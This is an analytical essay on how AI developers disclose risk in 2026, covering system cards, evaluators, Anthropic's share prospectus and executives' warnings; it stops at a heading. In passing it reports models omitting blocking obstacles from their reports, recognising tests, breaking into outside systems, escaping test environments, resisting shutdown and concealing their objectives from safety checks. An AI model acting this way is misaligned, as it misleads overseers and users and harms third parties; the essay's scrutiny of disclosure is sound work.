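Companies write launch announcements to sell the model, and most buyers will probably read the announcement before the system card. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* opens with the line "A new standard for professional work" and then claims better results at lower cost. "Safety and alignment" is the sixth of its seven headings, just before pricing. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026) repeats one of OpenAI's specific performance claims, that Astra beat Claude Fable 5.2 by 5.5 points on a test of professional work at 5% of the cost.

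OpenAI did include some unwelcome findings in the announcement. It reported that the new models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but that in two tests they more often failed to mention an obstacle, such as a missing file, that had blocked their work. It added that new instructions in Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduce the problem. This disclosure is useful to a bank, whose staff might otherwise assume that an agent had checked every account when it could not open some of them.

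The card's emphasis is different. OpenAI's overview starts with the models' record cyber abilities, then gives Astra's High rating for self-improvement. It also reports weaker resistance to jailbreaks and more signs that Astra could tell when someone was testing it. Both companies' autumn cards contain evidence that their newest models may be harder to monitor. News coverage can bring some of this to more readers. A day after the launch, EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) focused mainly on the risk levels.

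The release of GPT-6 Astra in September shows how an accurate figure can mislead without its context. In the announcement, OpenAI called Astra "our most aligned model" and told customers they could delegate tasks with greater confidence. It supported this with a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond what it was authorised to do. GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards used in the finished product, did so in 48% of cases, compared with 0% for Astra.

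Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI expanded its section on the limits of its testing. The company explained that observing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable in other settings. It also clarified which tests it had built after training and how one of them related to that training. This matters because a model may do well on a test that resembles its training and still fail elsewhere.

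Simple arithmetic gives another reason for caution. If a test produces no failures in *n* independent attempts, the true failure rate could still plausibly be as high as about 3/*n* (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval). Suppose a developer made 300 attempts:

3 ÷ 300 = 1%

A bank whose agent handled 10,000 equally difficult tasks could then see up to about 100 failures, even though the advertised rate was 0%. The calculation also assumes that the bank's tasks resemble the test, an assumption OpenAI warned against in its revision.

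Anthropic's announcements also vary. When it launched Claude Fable 5 in June, it told customers directly that the model's abilities in cybersecurity and biology posed a substantial risk of helping malicious users. In the same announcement, it described the model's level of misaligned behaviour as low and referred readers to the system card for the full assessment.

Over the summer, Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests, and in one case Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library. Anthropic wrote that earlier cards had described milder forms of the same recklessness. In its September card, it raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm by misaligned models from "very low" to "low". A business that adopted Claude in June and read only that model's card would have missed the change.

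Developers also correct cards without issuing new ones. Two days after the June release, Anthropic added a list of changes to its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Several figures had listed the wrong version of the model, which could have confused customers about whether a result applied to the product on sale.

### Late and missing cards in 2025

In 2025 several developers released important models before publishing a system card, or without one. Google released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro in March and published a short model card about three weeks later. In August, 60 British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking the commitments it made at the Seoul summit. Google replied that it was meeting its public commitments and that Gemini 2.5 had undergone rigorous safety checks, including by outside testers.

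OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model. xAI, then the maker of Grok, launched Grok 4 in July without a card and published one in August. Researchers at rival companies criticised the delay. Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, responded that the company had tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities, although xAI had not yet published the results.

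OpenAI's reason is the most defensible of the three. A full card for every minor model would take a lot of work and might add little. But outsiders can't easily confirm that a model is minor without seeing some results, so a short document is better than none. OpenAI now often publishes one. Its *Deployment safety* page lists an addendum to the GPT-6 Astra card covering GPT-6.1 Terra, and separate cards for an image generator, a voice model and a tool that detects images of child sexual abuse.

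In October 2026, Google published *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, an account of its safety work on a newer model. California law requires every large frontier developer, including SpaceXSI, which now runs Grok, to publish a risk summary with each new frontier model. OpenAI has denied a watchdog's allegation that it broke this law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex.

### How companies compare

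In Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), researchers at Stanford and other universities score 13 companies on whether they adequately disclose each of 100 pieces of information. Seven companies, including Google, OpenAI and Meta, submitted reports on their own models. The researchers prepared reports for the other six, including Anthropic and xAI, according to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025).

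*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reported that companies' average transparency score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney, which makes an image generator, scored 14 each. Companies disclosed least about their training data, use of computing power, and how people used their models after release.

Stanford headlined its article on the results *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), but the 18-point fall in the average score exaggerates any decline. The researchers had added indicators and made several existing ones stricter, so a company could disclose as much as before and still score lower. They also included xAI and Midjourney for the first time. Without those two, the average would have been about 45, still well below the earlier 58. The stricter indicators could account for some of the remaining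 gap, but the averages alone don't show how much.

The index is also a poor guide to catastrophic risk, because a company can disclose a lot about a model that poses little danger. IBM came first with Granite 3.3, a relatively small model for businesses. Every model in the index, including Claude 4 and OpenAI's o3, is now old.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, grades companies' safety practices instead. For the grades it published in December 2025, a panel of independent experts assessed eight companies on 35 indicators. Anthropic and OpenAI shared the top grade, C+. No company received better than a D for existential safety, which covers a company's plans for keeping control of systems far more capable than people. The grades depend heavily on what the panel's members think a good plan would look like, and the institute has called for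 a pause in advanced AI development. The low marks for existential safety are still informative because the companies don't grade themselves on anything comparable.

Outside the large developers, risk reporting is much thinner. Pooja Rao, Sanja Šćepanović and colleagues examined nearly half a million model cards from Hugging Face, a site where anyone can share a model, using data from 2024. Only 14% of the cards mentioned risks, and 96% of those had copied the text from a small set of other cards. The share of cards with original text about risk was therefore tiny:

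14% × 4% ≈ 0.6%

That is about one card in 180. Developers who did write about risk focused on technical problems such as bias and said little about fraud and manipulation, which are common in real incidents. Many of the models were probably small variations on others, so copying the warnings may be reasonable. Even so, a business that picks a free model from such a site can't expect its card to resemble Anthropic's.

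### Who checks a card

Developers run most of the tests themselves. Anthropic acknowledges this in its September card. It says outside evaluators also test the model, with and without its safety training, and inform its risk ratings and launch decisions. METR's findings on AI research, for example, were consistent with Anthropic's low rating. Another partner noticed Mythos 5.1 reading files outside its test environment, which Anthropic rated as low in severity. The contents list of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also includes sections on alignment tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute and the safety lab Apollo Research.

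In these cases the evaluator sees a model for a limited time, and the developer decides what to include in the card. Both companies began longer arrangements in autumn 2026. After the summer's break-ins, Anthropic first agreed to eight weeks of work with METR, with an option to extend. In October it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six METR staff had access similar to its employees'. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

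The following month, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations (METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire) in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each works within a scope agreed with OpenAI. They publish independently, although OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for a delay.

These terms are clearly better than a paragraph in the developer's own card, because an evaluator that disagrees can now tell the public. But an evaluator may have nothing to report about a danger that its agreement does not cover, and a delayed report may be out of date. OpenAI replaced GPT-6 Astra with GPT-6.2 Astra as its leading model after 75 days, so a report that arrived three months late could describe a model that most customers had stopped using.

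Anthropic compared METR's staff to the examiners who work inside large banks. The comparison describes their access better than their authority. US bank examiners work for the government and a bank cannot turn them away, whereas METR works at Anthropic by agreement. Neither company has given evaluators the power to stop a release.

### What developers withhold, and why

Developers leave information out of system cards mainly to prevent misuse and protect their commercial interests. A detailed account of a biological test could help someone plan an attack, and a list of successful jailbreaks could help others attempt them. A rival could also copy an architecture or training method. Anthropic redacts some passages from its published risk reports, which assess the overall danger from its models, and the August edition includes a section on the scope of those redactions. California also permits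 redactions to protect trade secrets and public safety, if the developer describes and justifies them as far as it can.

Both reasons are sound, but critics answer that they do not justify every omission. A developer can report how many people took part in a biological test, how much the model helped and how uncertain the result is, without publishing the task. Anthropic did much of this for Mythos 5.2. Mowshowitz asked for the score that would have triggered a higher rating, and publishing it would not obviously help an attacker or a competitor.

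Developers have reason to leave room for judgement but not to withhold the number altogether, because they could publish in advance the score at which they expect to act and explain any decision to depart from it. A developer could argue that fixed scores would make the ratings worse. Tests go out of date as models improve, and a company that had promised to act at a particular score might have to restrict a harmless model or release a dangerous one that scored just below it. Staff might also train the model to do well on the test.

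When information really is dangerous or secret, the best available option is to show it to an outside evaluator. An evaluator with full access can read a redacted passage and tell the public whether it changes the conclusion. Anthropic's August report is well suited to this kind of review because the company divides its argument into eight numbered claims, such as that the expected harm from known misalignment is low, and lists the limitations. METR could publicly dispute one claim without revealing the confidential evidence behind it. A large business customer might negotiate a similar briefing under a confidentiality agreement, but a subscriber would have to rely on what the evaluator is free to publish.

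## Anthropic's 2026 share prospectus: what investors were told

Customers who want to know how dangerous Claude might be depend largely on what Anthropic and its evaluators choose to publish. People who buy Anthropic's shares have firmer rights, because the Securities Act of 1933 lets investors sue if a company leaves something important out of its prospectus.

### Why companies list their risks

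The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US share sales, requires companies to write their risk factors in plain English. Rules it adopted in 2020 encourage companies to be specific by requiring them to put risks that could apply to any business at the end, under a "general" heading. A company whose risk factors exceed 15 pages must also add a summary of no more than two pages.

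Section 11 of the Securities Act gives companies a strong reason to comply. Buyers can sue if, when it took effect, the registration statement (which includes the prospectus) misstated a material fact or left out one that investors needed. They don't have to prove the company meant to deceive them. Directors and underwriters (the banks that sell the shares) can defend themselves by showing they investigated carefully, but the company has no such defence.

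Suppose someone bought 100 Anthropic shares at the offer price of $83, for $8,300. A danger that Anthropic had failed to disclose then comes to light, and the shares are worth $50 when the buyer sues. The claim is for up to $3,300, though Anthropic could reduce it by proving that something else caused part of the fall. A buyer who paid $111.50 a share on the first morning of trading would have lost $6,150 but could still claim only $3,300, because the law measures losses from the offer price. For all the shares in the offering, the most that buyers could recover is:

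980,000,000 × $83 ≈ $81.3 billion

Subscribers and bystanders can't sue under Section 11 of the Securities Act unless they bought the shares. Anthropic's consumer terms limit the damages a $20-a-month subscriber can recover to $120.

Companies can also face legal trouble for describing something that has already happened as only a possibility. In 2023 a federal appeals court in California let shareholders proceed with a lawsuit against Facebook, which had warned that misuse of personal data could hurt its business when the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had already misused such data. Anthropic's lawyers seem to have learned from this case. The company told investors that its safeguards "have been and may in the future again be circumvented", as ABC News quotes the filing, and disclosed that four of its models had entered outside systems without permission during tests.

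### From danger to humanity to danger to the business

The risk factors in the October 26 filing run to about 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's, according to Mills. Ortutay counted 93 pages of risks out of 335 (28%), compared with 38 out of more than 250 (about 15%) in SpaceX's prospectus. *Anthropic's IPO statement* (Carpenter, 2026), a blogger's sceptical commentary, counts 135 uses of "harm" or "harmful" in the whole document.

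However, a long risk section is weak evidence of danger. The second-longest in Mills's comparison, at 50,400 words, belongs to Quantinuum, a quantum computing company whose machines are not expected to threaten human survival. Anthropic's warning of existential risk is one sentence of 61 words.

In that sentence Anthropic attributed the concern to people inside and outside the company. It didn't say whether the company agrees with them, and it gave no probability. But Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, estimated a greater than 10% chance that AI could kill humans within the next decade, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic warns AI may pose 'existential risks to humanity' in IPO filing* (2026), which reported the warning on September 29.

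Elsewhere in the risk factors, Anthropic explained how a disaster would affect its shareholders. In a passage Ortutay quotes, it said that even if its own models caused no harm, a serious incident involving any frontier AI could lead to a public backlash and "sweeping regulatory responses that could adversely affect our business". Harm to people comes into this account only as a cause of harm to the business. Securities law is concerned with the harm to the business, so the section describes almost every danger as leading to a cost for the company.

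Anthropic also warned that AI systems could "take harmful actions independently and at scale without human intervention". This might happen because a system's aims differ from what people intended, because someone specified its goal wrongly, or because it acts to preserve itself. According to Mills, Anthropic added that AI models, including its own, have behaved in ways that resemble blackmail and have tried to resist being shut down.

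Some of this danger would begin inside Anthropic, where Claude writes a large and growing share of the code and does more and more of the research, including safety research. Anthropic told investors that a misaligned model could "undermine that work" or introduce weaknesses into the training of later models, Nolan reports. A flaw could therefore pass from one version of Claude to the next and become harder to find each time. Safety researchers regard this as one way that people could lose control of AI. Carpenter quotes the consequence Anthropic gave for this risk, which was damage to "our ability to deploy the most advanced, capable, and useful AI models". That greatly understates what could follow, although it may be the effect shareholders would notice first.

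### Safety measures that fall behind

Anthropic admitted that its models' abilities may "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" safety measures (quoted by Mills). It said it might not notice that development had sped up until afterwards. It listed safety incidents, regulatory intervention, and damage to its reputation and business as possible consequences.

A week later, Anthropic made this warning more urgent. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, compared the October filing with the November 2 amendment and found that Anthropic had added that it "may imminently meet" its own safety framework's definition of dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI, which could trigger extra safety rules.

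A week after the amendment, Anthropic concluded in the system card for Mythos 5.2 that the model had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research. The two statements are compatible because the amendment was a forecast of something imminent. A business choosing a supplier would want the forecast as well as the current rating, particularly before signing a one-year contract, but the forecast appeared in an investor document that few procurement teams would think to open.

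Anthropic's finances make it harder to slow down. Its commitments, nearly all for computing power, had reached about $895.4 billion by the time of the amendment, while its revenue in the third quarter was about $17 billion. At that rate the commitments equal more than 13 years of revenue:

$895.4 billion ÷ (4 × $17 billion) ≈ 13.2

Anthropic may be able to pay, since its revenue has been growing fast and the payments stretch over many years. But some agreements require minimum payments whatever the demand, and a company with such bills would find it expensive to hold back a model while its safety staff caught up. The acceleration that Anthropic warns could outrun its safeguards is also part of the business plan shareholders are investing in. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the filing as a plan to have AI improve AI, and reports that Anthropic expects to lose to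 its rivals if it does not achieve this.

Anthropic also told investors that its ability to measure whether its models are aligned "may decline" because models have become better at getting round some safety techniques, partly by concealing their objectives or behaviour. Models could also work too fast for human reviewers to follow.

This may be the most important admission in the filing for customers, because it affects how far they can trust Anthropic's other documents. When Anthropic rates the risk from misaligned models as "low" in a system card, the rating depends on tests that a model might recognise or defeat. Shareholders could lose money if Anthropic releases a model it wrongly believes to be safe. A hospital or bank that uses the model could also be harmed, and would have less protection.

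### Misuse, insurance and the cost of caution

Anthropic was as direct with investors about weapons as it is in its system cards. It told them its most capable models have shown abilities that could provide "meaningful assistance to malicious actors" who want to make chemical, biological or other dangerous weapons. It also listed malware, phishing and attacks on infrastructure, and said misuse in biology could do even more harm than the AI-assisted cyberattacks that have already happened. Ortutay reports that Anthropic expects to be harmed itself if misuse causes damage or its safeguards fail.

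Anthropic's warning that insurers might be unable to pay for a catastrophe applies to all of these dangers. Without insurance, Anthropic and its shareholders would bear the loss themselves, but only up to a point, because shareholders can't lose more than they invested. At the offer price Anthropic was worth about $1.5 trillion, according to Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly prices its IPO at $83 per share*. Suppose an accident with no insurance did $5 trillion of damage and bankrupted the company:

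$5 trillion − $1.5 trillion = $3.5 trillion

Victims, other companies and governments would have to absorb at least $3.5 trillion, none of which is an investment risk. Governments sometimes agree in advance to share such losses. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, insurers stopped covering terrorism, and Congress agreed the following year to share the largest losses from future attacks. A similar scheme for AI would transfer part of the risk to taxpayers.

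The prospectus also lists Anthropic's caution among the risks. A safeguard can hurt shareholders by driving away a large customer, as well as by failing. Anthropic refused to let the government use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. In February President Trump said he had ordered federal agencies to stop using them, and the Department of War labelled the company a supply-chain risk. A district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, but an appeals panel upheld the label in September, and Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case. The company warned investors that the dispute could do "significant reputational harm" however it ends (quoted by Nolan).

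### What SpaceX, OpenAI and other companies disclosed

SpaceX, the company behind Grok, went public in June 2026. A two-page summary in its amended prospectus, the *S-1/A*, presents the main risks of AI as regulation, competition, the difficulty of integrating a new division, and shortages of power, water and chips. It does not mention human extinction or AI systems escaping control, although SpaceX's chief executive, Elon Musk, has often warned about both.

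In its discussion of AI regulation, SpaceX gave investors more detail about everyday harm. It warned that Grok's "Spicy" image mode and "Unhinged" voice mode could produce explicit, abusive or misleading content. It disclosed investigations and lawsuits over allegations that people had used its AI products to create nonconsensual sexual images, including images of children. SpaceX mentioned "AI deception" once in this discussion, in a long list between sycophancy and consumer protection. It also named California's frontier AI law as an example of rules that could raise its costs, without saying there that California wrote the law to prevent catastrophes.

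SpaceX's lawyers described a possible disaster, warning that a cyberattack on the company's satellites could set off a chain of collisions that made some orbits unusable. They also disclosed that the company's bylaws require arbitration for certain shareholder claims, and that this could limit investors' ability to pursue them. Such a clause weakens the threat of lawsuits, which is the main reason for writing a thorough prospectus.

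SpaceX's shareholders also have a financial interest in Anthropic's safety, because an accident that forced Anthropic to stop training models could cost SpaceX, its competitor, a great deal of money. In May, Anthropic agreed to rent computing power from SpaceX for $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, although either company can end the deal on 90 days' notice after the first three months.

OpenAI has also taken the first step towards selling shares. It submitted a confidential draft prospectus to the SEC in June 2026, according to CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*. Telecompaper's *OpenAI submits confidential filing for IPO* reports that the company announced the draft because it expected a leak, and had not decided when to go public. The SEC lets companies keep such drafts confidential until 15 days before the roadshow, when they present the shares to investors. Anthropic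 gave the public the minimum 15 days, from October 26 to November 10. Until OpenAI files publicly, outsiders can't compare its warnings with Anthropic's.

Companies that already trade on the stock market describe their risks in annual reports. *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 30,000 of these reports from over 7,000 companies. The share that mentioned a risk from AI rose from 4% in 2020 to more than 43% in 2024. Legal and competitive risks came up most often, and many passages were generic or gave little detail about how the company was responding.

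Most of these companies use AI rather than develop it, so their silence about extinction is unsurprising. The study is more useful as a warning that the mere presence of a paragraph about AI now gives an investor very little information. When mentions of a risk multiply more than tenfold in four years, some of the growth probably comes from lawyers who have read other companies' filings. Anthropic's filing stands out because the company includes facts about particular models and admits to failures that had already occurred.

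### What investors did with the warnings

Anthropic began its roadshow on November 10, planning to offer 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each (Anthropic, 2026). Eight days later, it priced 980 million shares at $83 each (Anthropic, 2026), making the offering 26% larger than the original would have been at $78 a share. It raised a record $81.3 billion, compared with SpaceX's $75 billion in June, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

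*Anthropic Opens Today With Demand Seven Times the Offering* (FitzGerald, 2026) reports that investors had ordered seven times as many shares as were available. That figure probably overstates demand, since investors often order more than they want when they expect to receive only a fraction. The shares opened at $111.50 on November 19 and closed at $97.17, about 13% lower. The closing price was still 17% above the offer price, on a day when US share indexes hit seven-month lows, according to *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026).

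The warnings did not visibly reduce demand. Direct Message News' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of "existential risks to humanity"* (2026) cites this in its complaint that investors can buy a share of the gains but nobody can buy their way out of the danger. Strong demand does not prove that investors disbelieved or ignored the warnings, however. They had known about the existential warning for seven weeks before the company set the price, and about Amodei's views for much longer. Demand might have been higher without the warning.

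There is also a reason why a rational investor who took the warning seriously might buy anyway. Suppose a share will be worth $120 if humanity survives and a government bond will be worth $100, and that neither will be worth anything after an extinction. If the chance of extinction is *p*, the expected values are:

share: (1 − *p*) × $120

bond: (1 − *p*) × $100

The share is worth 1.2 times as much as the bond whatever the probability of extinction, *p*. If *p* is 10%, the share is worth $108 and the bond $90. Someone who expected extinction might save less, but would have no reason to sell Anthropic shares and buy bonds.

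If a Claude model helped someone carry out an attack that killed thousands, Anthropic's shares would fall much further than most others, so investors who thought this likely should have offered less for them. The share price therefore partly reflects how investors judged the risk of accidents, lawsuits and regulation, mixed with their hopes for the company's growth, but it shows almost nothing about how they judged the risk of extinction.

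Investors could do little to reduce the dangers after buying shares. Each ordinary share has one vote, but on most matters a single share held through the founders' company carries 50.1% of the votes. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, elects most of the board. This arrangement could protect safety work from shareholders who wanted faster profits, but it would also prevent worried shareholders from forcing the company to slow down.

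### Candour or legal protection

Mills calls the filing "an unusually candid warning", but Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, treats alignment mostly as an ordinary engineering matter, and plays the danger down "quite a lot". He thinks the company wanted to claim a great mission while sounding as much like a normal business as possible.

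They are mostly responding to different parts of the document. Anthropic was specific about how current models behave, saying they have resisted being shut down, got round safeguards and entered other organisations' systems. If the company had hidden these facts, they would have been the most likely to feature in a lawsuit. A lawyer who cared only about avoiding liability would have advised disclosing them, so the disclosure doesn't show whether Anthropic was motivated by honesty or caution. The facts are equally useful to investors either way.

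Extinction is a harder case because it raises Ervine's question of who could sue. If Anthropic had wanted only to avoid lawsuits, it could have left the sentence out, but it might have had several other reasons to include it.

Investors could sue Anthropic long before any extinction. If a model escaped its developer's control for a week and Congress responded by suspending the sale of all frontier models, Anthropic's shares would collapse, and investors could argue that the company had known about the danger and failed to tell them. The existential warning would help Anthropic defend itself. The company could add that Amodei had published his own estimates, so the risk was already part of the total mix of information.

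Those public estimates also made it awkward to omit the subject, because a plaintiff could have cited them against a prospectus that didn't mention extinction. But this only partly explains the disclosure, since Musk's warnings were equally public and SpaceX still kept the danger out of its summary. The same securities law applied to both companies, so the difference must come partly from what each wanted to say.

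Anthropic may also have wanted the warning because it helps sell the shares. The founders wrote in their letter to investors that anything as powerful as AI "can be used for ill as well as good", and that they started the company largely to help the world avoid the dangers. Ortutay observes that the combination of enormous risk and enormous potential is in some ways Anthropic's main selling point. A warning that AI could end humanity implies that the technology is extremely powerful and gives investors a reason to prefer a developer that says it is careful.

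In the filing, Anthropic seems candid about what its models have done but evasive about how likely it thinks the worst outcome is. In fewer words than it used, it could have written that its chief executive puts the chance of disaster at between 10% and 25% and, if true, that other managers disagree. The figure was already public, though repeating it might have made it the headline of every report about the sale.

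### A prospectus for the public

Four days after Anthropic filed, Chakravorti (2026) argued in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors* that the prospectus contained little about the risks to everyone else. He proposed a second prospectus for the public. He noted that investor prospectuses grew out of the railway manias, when investors needed protection from promoters.

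A public prospectus could include the harm that securities law leaves out, such as the $3.5 trillion in the earlier example, but it would be hard to enforce. Section 11 works because each buyer paid a known price and can calculate a loss. A member of the public who read a misleading statement about biological weapons paid nothing for it, and probably couldn't show a loss until an attack took place. A regulator would therefore have to check the document and fine companies for errors. Otherwise, lawyers might write another 69,800 words in which the important information is just as hard to find.

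A second prospectus would overlap with the safety frameworks and summaries of catastrophic risk that California already requires large developers to publish, and critics could also object to it on those grounds. But it could add the forecasts and financial pressures that Anthropic disclosed only to investors, including the possibility that the company will soon meet its threshold for accelerated research. A simpler reform would require developers to repeat in their system cards any statement about catastrophic risk that they make in a securities filing.

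More modest proposals would work within existing securities law. In December 2025 the SEC's Investor Advisory Committee recommended that companies define what they mean by AI, explain how their boards oversee it, and report its material effects on their operations and consumers. Common definitions would make the generic passages in annual reports easier to compare. But the committee aimed its recommendation at companies in general, and it would not require a frontier developer to estimate how many people an accident could kill.

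Any such reform would also not cover companies that don't sell shares to the public. Anthropic was founded in 2021 and developed several generations of Claude before it had to publish a prospectus. OpenAI, which has more users, has not yet had to publish one.

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' profits against the interests of people the company affects and its stated purpose, the "long-term benefit of humanity". Under Delaware law, only shareholders can sue to enforce that duty, and in a listed company they must hold at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. At the offer price, the $2 million threshold is about 24,100 shares.

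As a listed company, Anthropic must now file public quarterly and annual reports and update its risk factors when they change materially. If it reaches the threshold it described as imminent, it will probably have to tell investors, and customers can read the same report for free.

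## Executives' public warnings and the lawsuit that quotes them

Anthropic warned investors about existential risk without giving a probability of disaster, although its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had publicly given one a year earlier. Leaders of the other large developers have also warned of catastrophe, in some cases before they had AI products to sell. Four nonprofits, Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and The Alliance for Secure AI, quote many of these executives' statements in their *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, which they filed against five developers on November 12, 2026.

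### Warnings since 2014

The nonprofits quote or cite every statement in this table except the May 2023 statement published by the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit.

| Date | Speaker | Warning |
|---|---|---|
| October 2014 | Elon Musk, SpaceX | Developing AI is like "summoning the demon" |
| February 2015 | Sam Altman, later OpenAI's chief executive | Superhuman machine intelligence is "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity" |
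| 2015 | Altman | AI will "most likely lead to the end of the world" |
| April 2023 | Musk | AI could cause "civilization destruction" |
| May 2023 | Altman, Amodei, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and many researchers | Reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, like preventing pandemics and nuclear war |
| July 2023 | Amodei | AI could contribute to a large-scale biological attack |
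| April 2025 | Google DeepMind | AI that matches people at most mental tasks could plausibly arrive by 2030 and cause harms that "permanently destroy humanity" |
| September 2025 | Amodei | There is about a 25% chance that the future of AI goes "really, really badly" |

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, has used milder language. The nonprofits quote him as saying that superhuman AI raises "many important concerns", including its misuse in hacking and biology and the need for people to stay in control of it. He did not estimate how likely a disaster was.

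Amodei put the chance that the future goes "really, really badly" at 25%. News reports sometimes shorten this to a 25% chance that AI destroys humanity, but the number covers more than extinction. A future that went that badly could also be a lasting dictatorship or a disaster that most people survived. Amodei also put the chance of a good outcome at 3 in 4, according to ABC News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026).

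Altman's remark about the end of the world continued, "In the meantime, there will be great companies created." The nonprofits cite a 2024 article from a Stanford research institute for the remark, which may have been a dark joke. His February 2015 blog post, published before OpenAI was founded that December, is better evidence of what he believed because he wrote it himself and was making a serious argument.

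### Calls to slow down, June to September 2026

By 2026 the same companies were asking for rules and, in some cases, a slower pace. OpenAI's *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI*, released on June 3, 2026, focused more on regulation than on slowing down. It proposed a stronger federal body for testing AI, a government-wide plan to prepare for the dangers, and a national framework that draws on state safety laws.

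Anthropic went further a day later in a report called "When AI Builds Itself", warning of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and build their own successors with little human help. Claude was already writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its own products, according to Tom's Hardware. Anthropic said the world should have "the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development", as quoted in Scientific American. Supporting that option doesn't commit Anthropic to pausing, although headlines described the statement as a call for a pause.

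Both companies were also preparing to sell shares, and Nolan puts Anthropic's value at almost $1 trillion at the time. Stan (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic warn of AI risks while racing to IPO* that, in the same two weeks, the companies released their most powerful models yet, offered developers free tools and filed confidential draft prospectuses.

*Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that more than 1,100 employees of frontier developers signed an open letter in July asking the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. The signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist and co-founders of Anthropic. The letter followed reports that two OpenAI models had escaped a closed test environment. The signatories wanted a way to verify a slowdown and to hold every company to the same rules at once, according to Fortune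 (2026).

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called a race towards recursive self-improvement risky in an essay on September 6, and favoured both voluntary steps to slow down and binding rules. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI's chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*, he also wanted outside auditors, governments or international bodies to enforce developers' safety frameworks, and regulators to make companies publish their progress towards self-improvement.

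Fortune (2026) reports that, at about the same time, OpenAI announced that its research staff were using 3.1 days of work by AI agents for every day of human work, and that it was making "strong progress" towards an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"*, reports that OpenAI had also begun training on August 28 a model significantly more powerful than GPT-6 Astra.

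A company can sincerely want everyone to slow down and still refuse to go first. If OpenAI stopped training for a year and its competitors did not, it would lose customers and the world might be no safer. But this also makes it hard to tell whether a company's call for a slowdown is sincere, because a company that only wanted to look responsible could offer to slow down if its rivals did, expecting them to refuse.

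### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Two days after Pachocki's essay, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, announced that he was leaving the industry. He wrote on X that the two companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Superintelligence means AI far more capable than people.

Stanciuc (2026) points out in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Coxon did not accuse either company of faking its safety work. Coxon thought the work was inadequate for the pressure the companies were under, and that private firms should not make this decision alone. He also said he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety to stay ahead of its competitors, but he feared it would have to cut corners later.

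Some of Coxon's colleagues agreed with him in public. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, gave his estimate of a more than 10% chance of extinction within a decade in a reply to Coxon. He wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but said it did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Samuel Marks, another senior safety researcher there, said that the more senior employees were, the more concerned they were. Marks was speaking for himself, not for the company.

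Anthropic replied that it had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry" and had always been open about the risks, according to City AM's *Anthropic touts 'strongest safeguards' as AI warning dogs IPO push*. It pointed to its tests for dangerous abilities and its safety framework, and said it supported a "lawful, verifiable way" for companies to coordinate the pace of their releases. In the remarks City AM quotes, Anthropic's spokesperson did not dispute Hubinger's estimate.

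Hubinger stressed that the risk from current models was low and that his concern was the superintelligence they might help to build. A week earlier, Anthropic had similarly rated the risk of catastrophic harm by its current models, if misaligned, as "low" in its system card. Someone deciding whether to use Claude that month could therefore accept both Hubinger's warning and Anthropic's rating, but their subscription would help to pay for the later systems that worried him.

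Coxon's post had more than 100 million views within days. Jan Leike had made a similar complaint when he left OpenAI in May 2024, and his post drew 6.1 million views. Lichtenberg attributes part of the difference to a backlash against data centres, which most Americans had come to oppose in early 2026. He also cites the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who described how repetition alone can make a claim seem more plausible. This can happen with both true and false claims, so the size of Coxon's audience is not evidence that he was better informed than Leike.

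### Are the warnings marketing?

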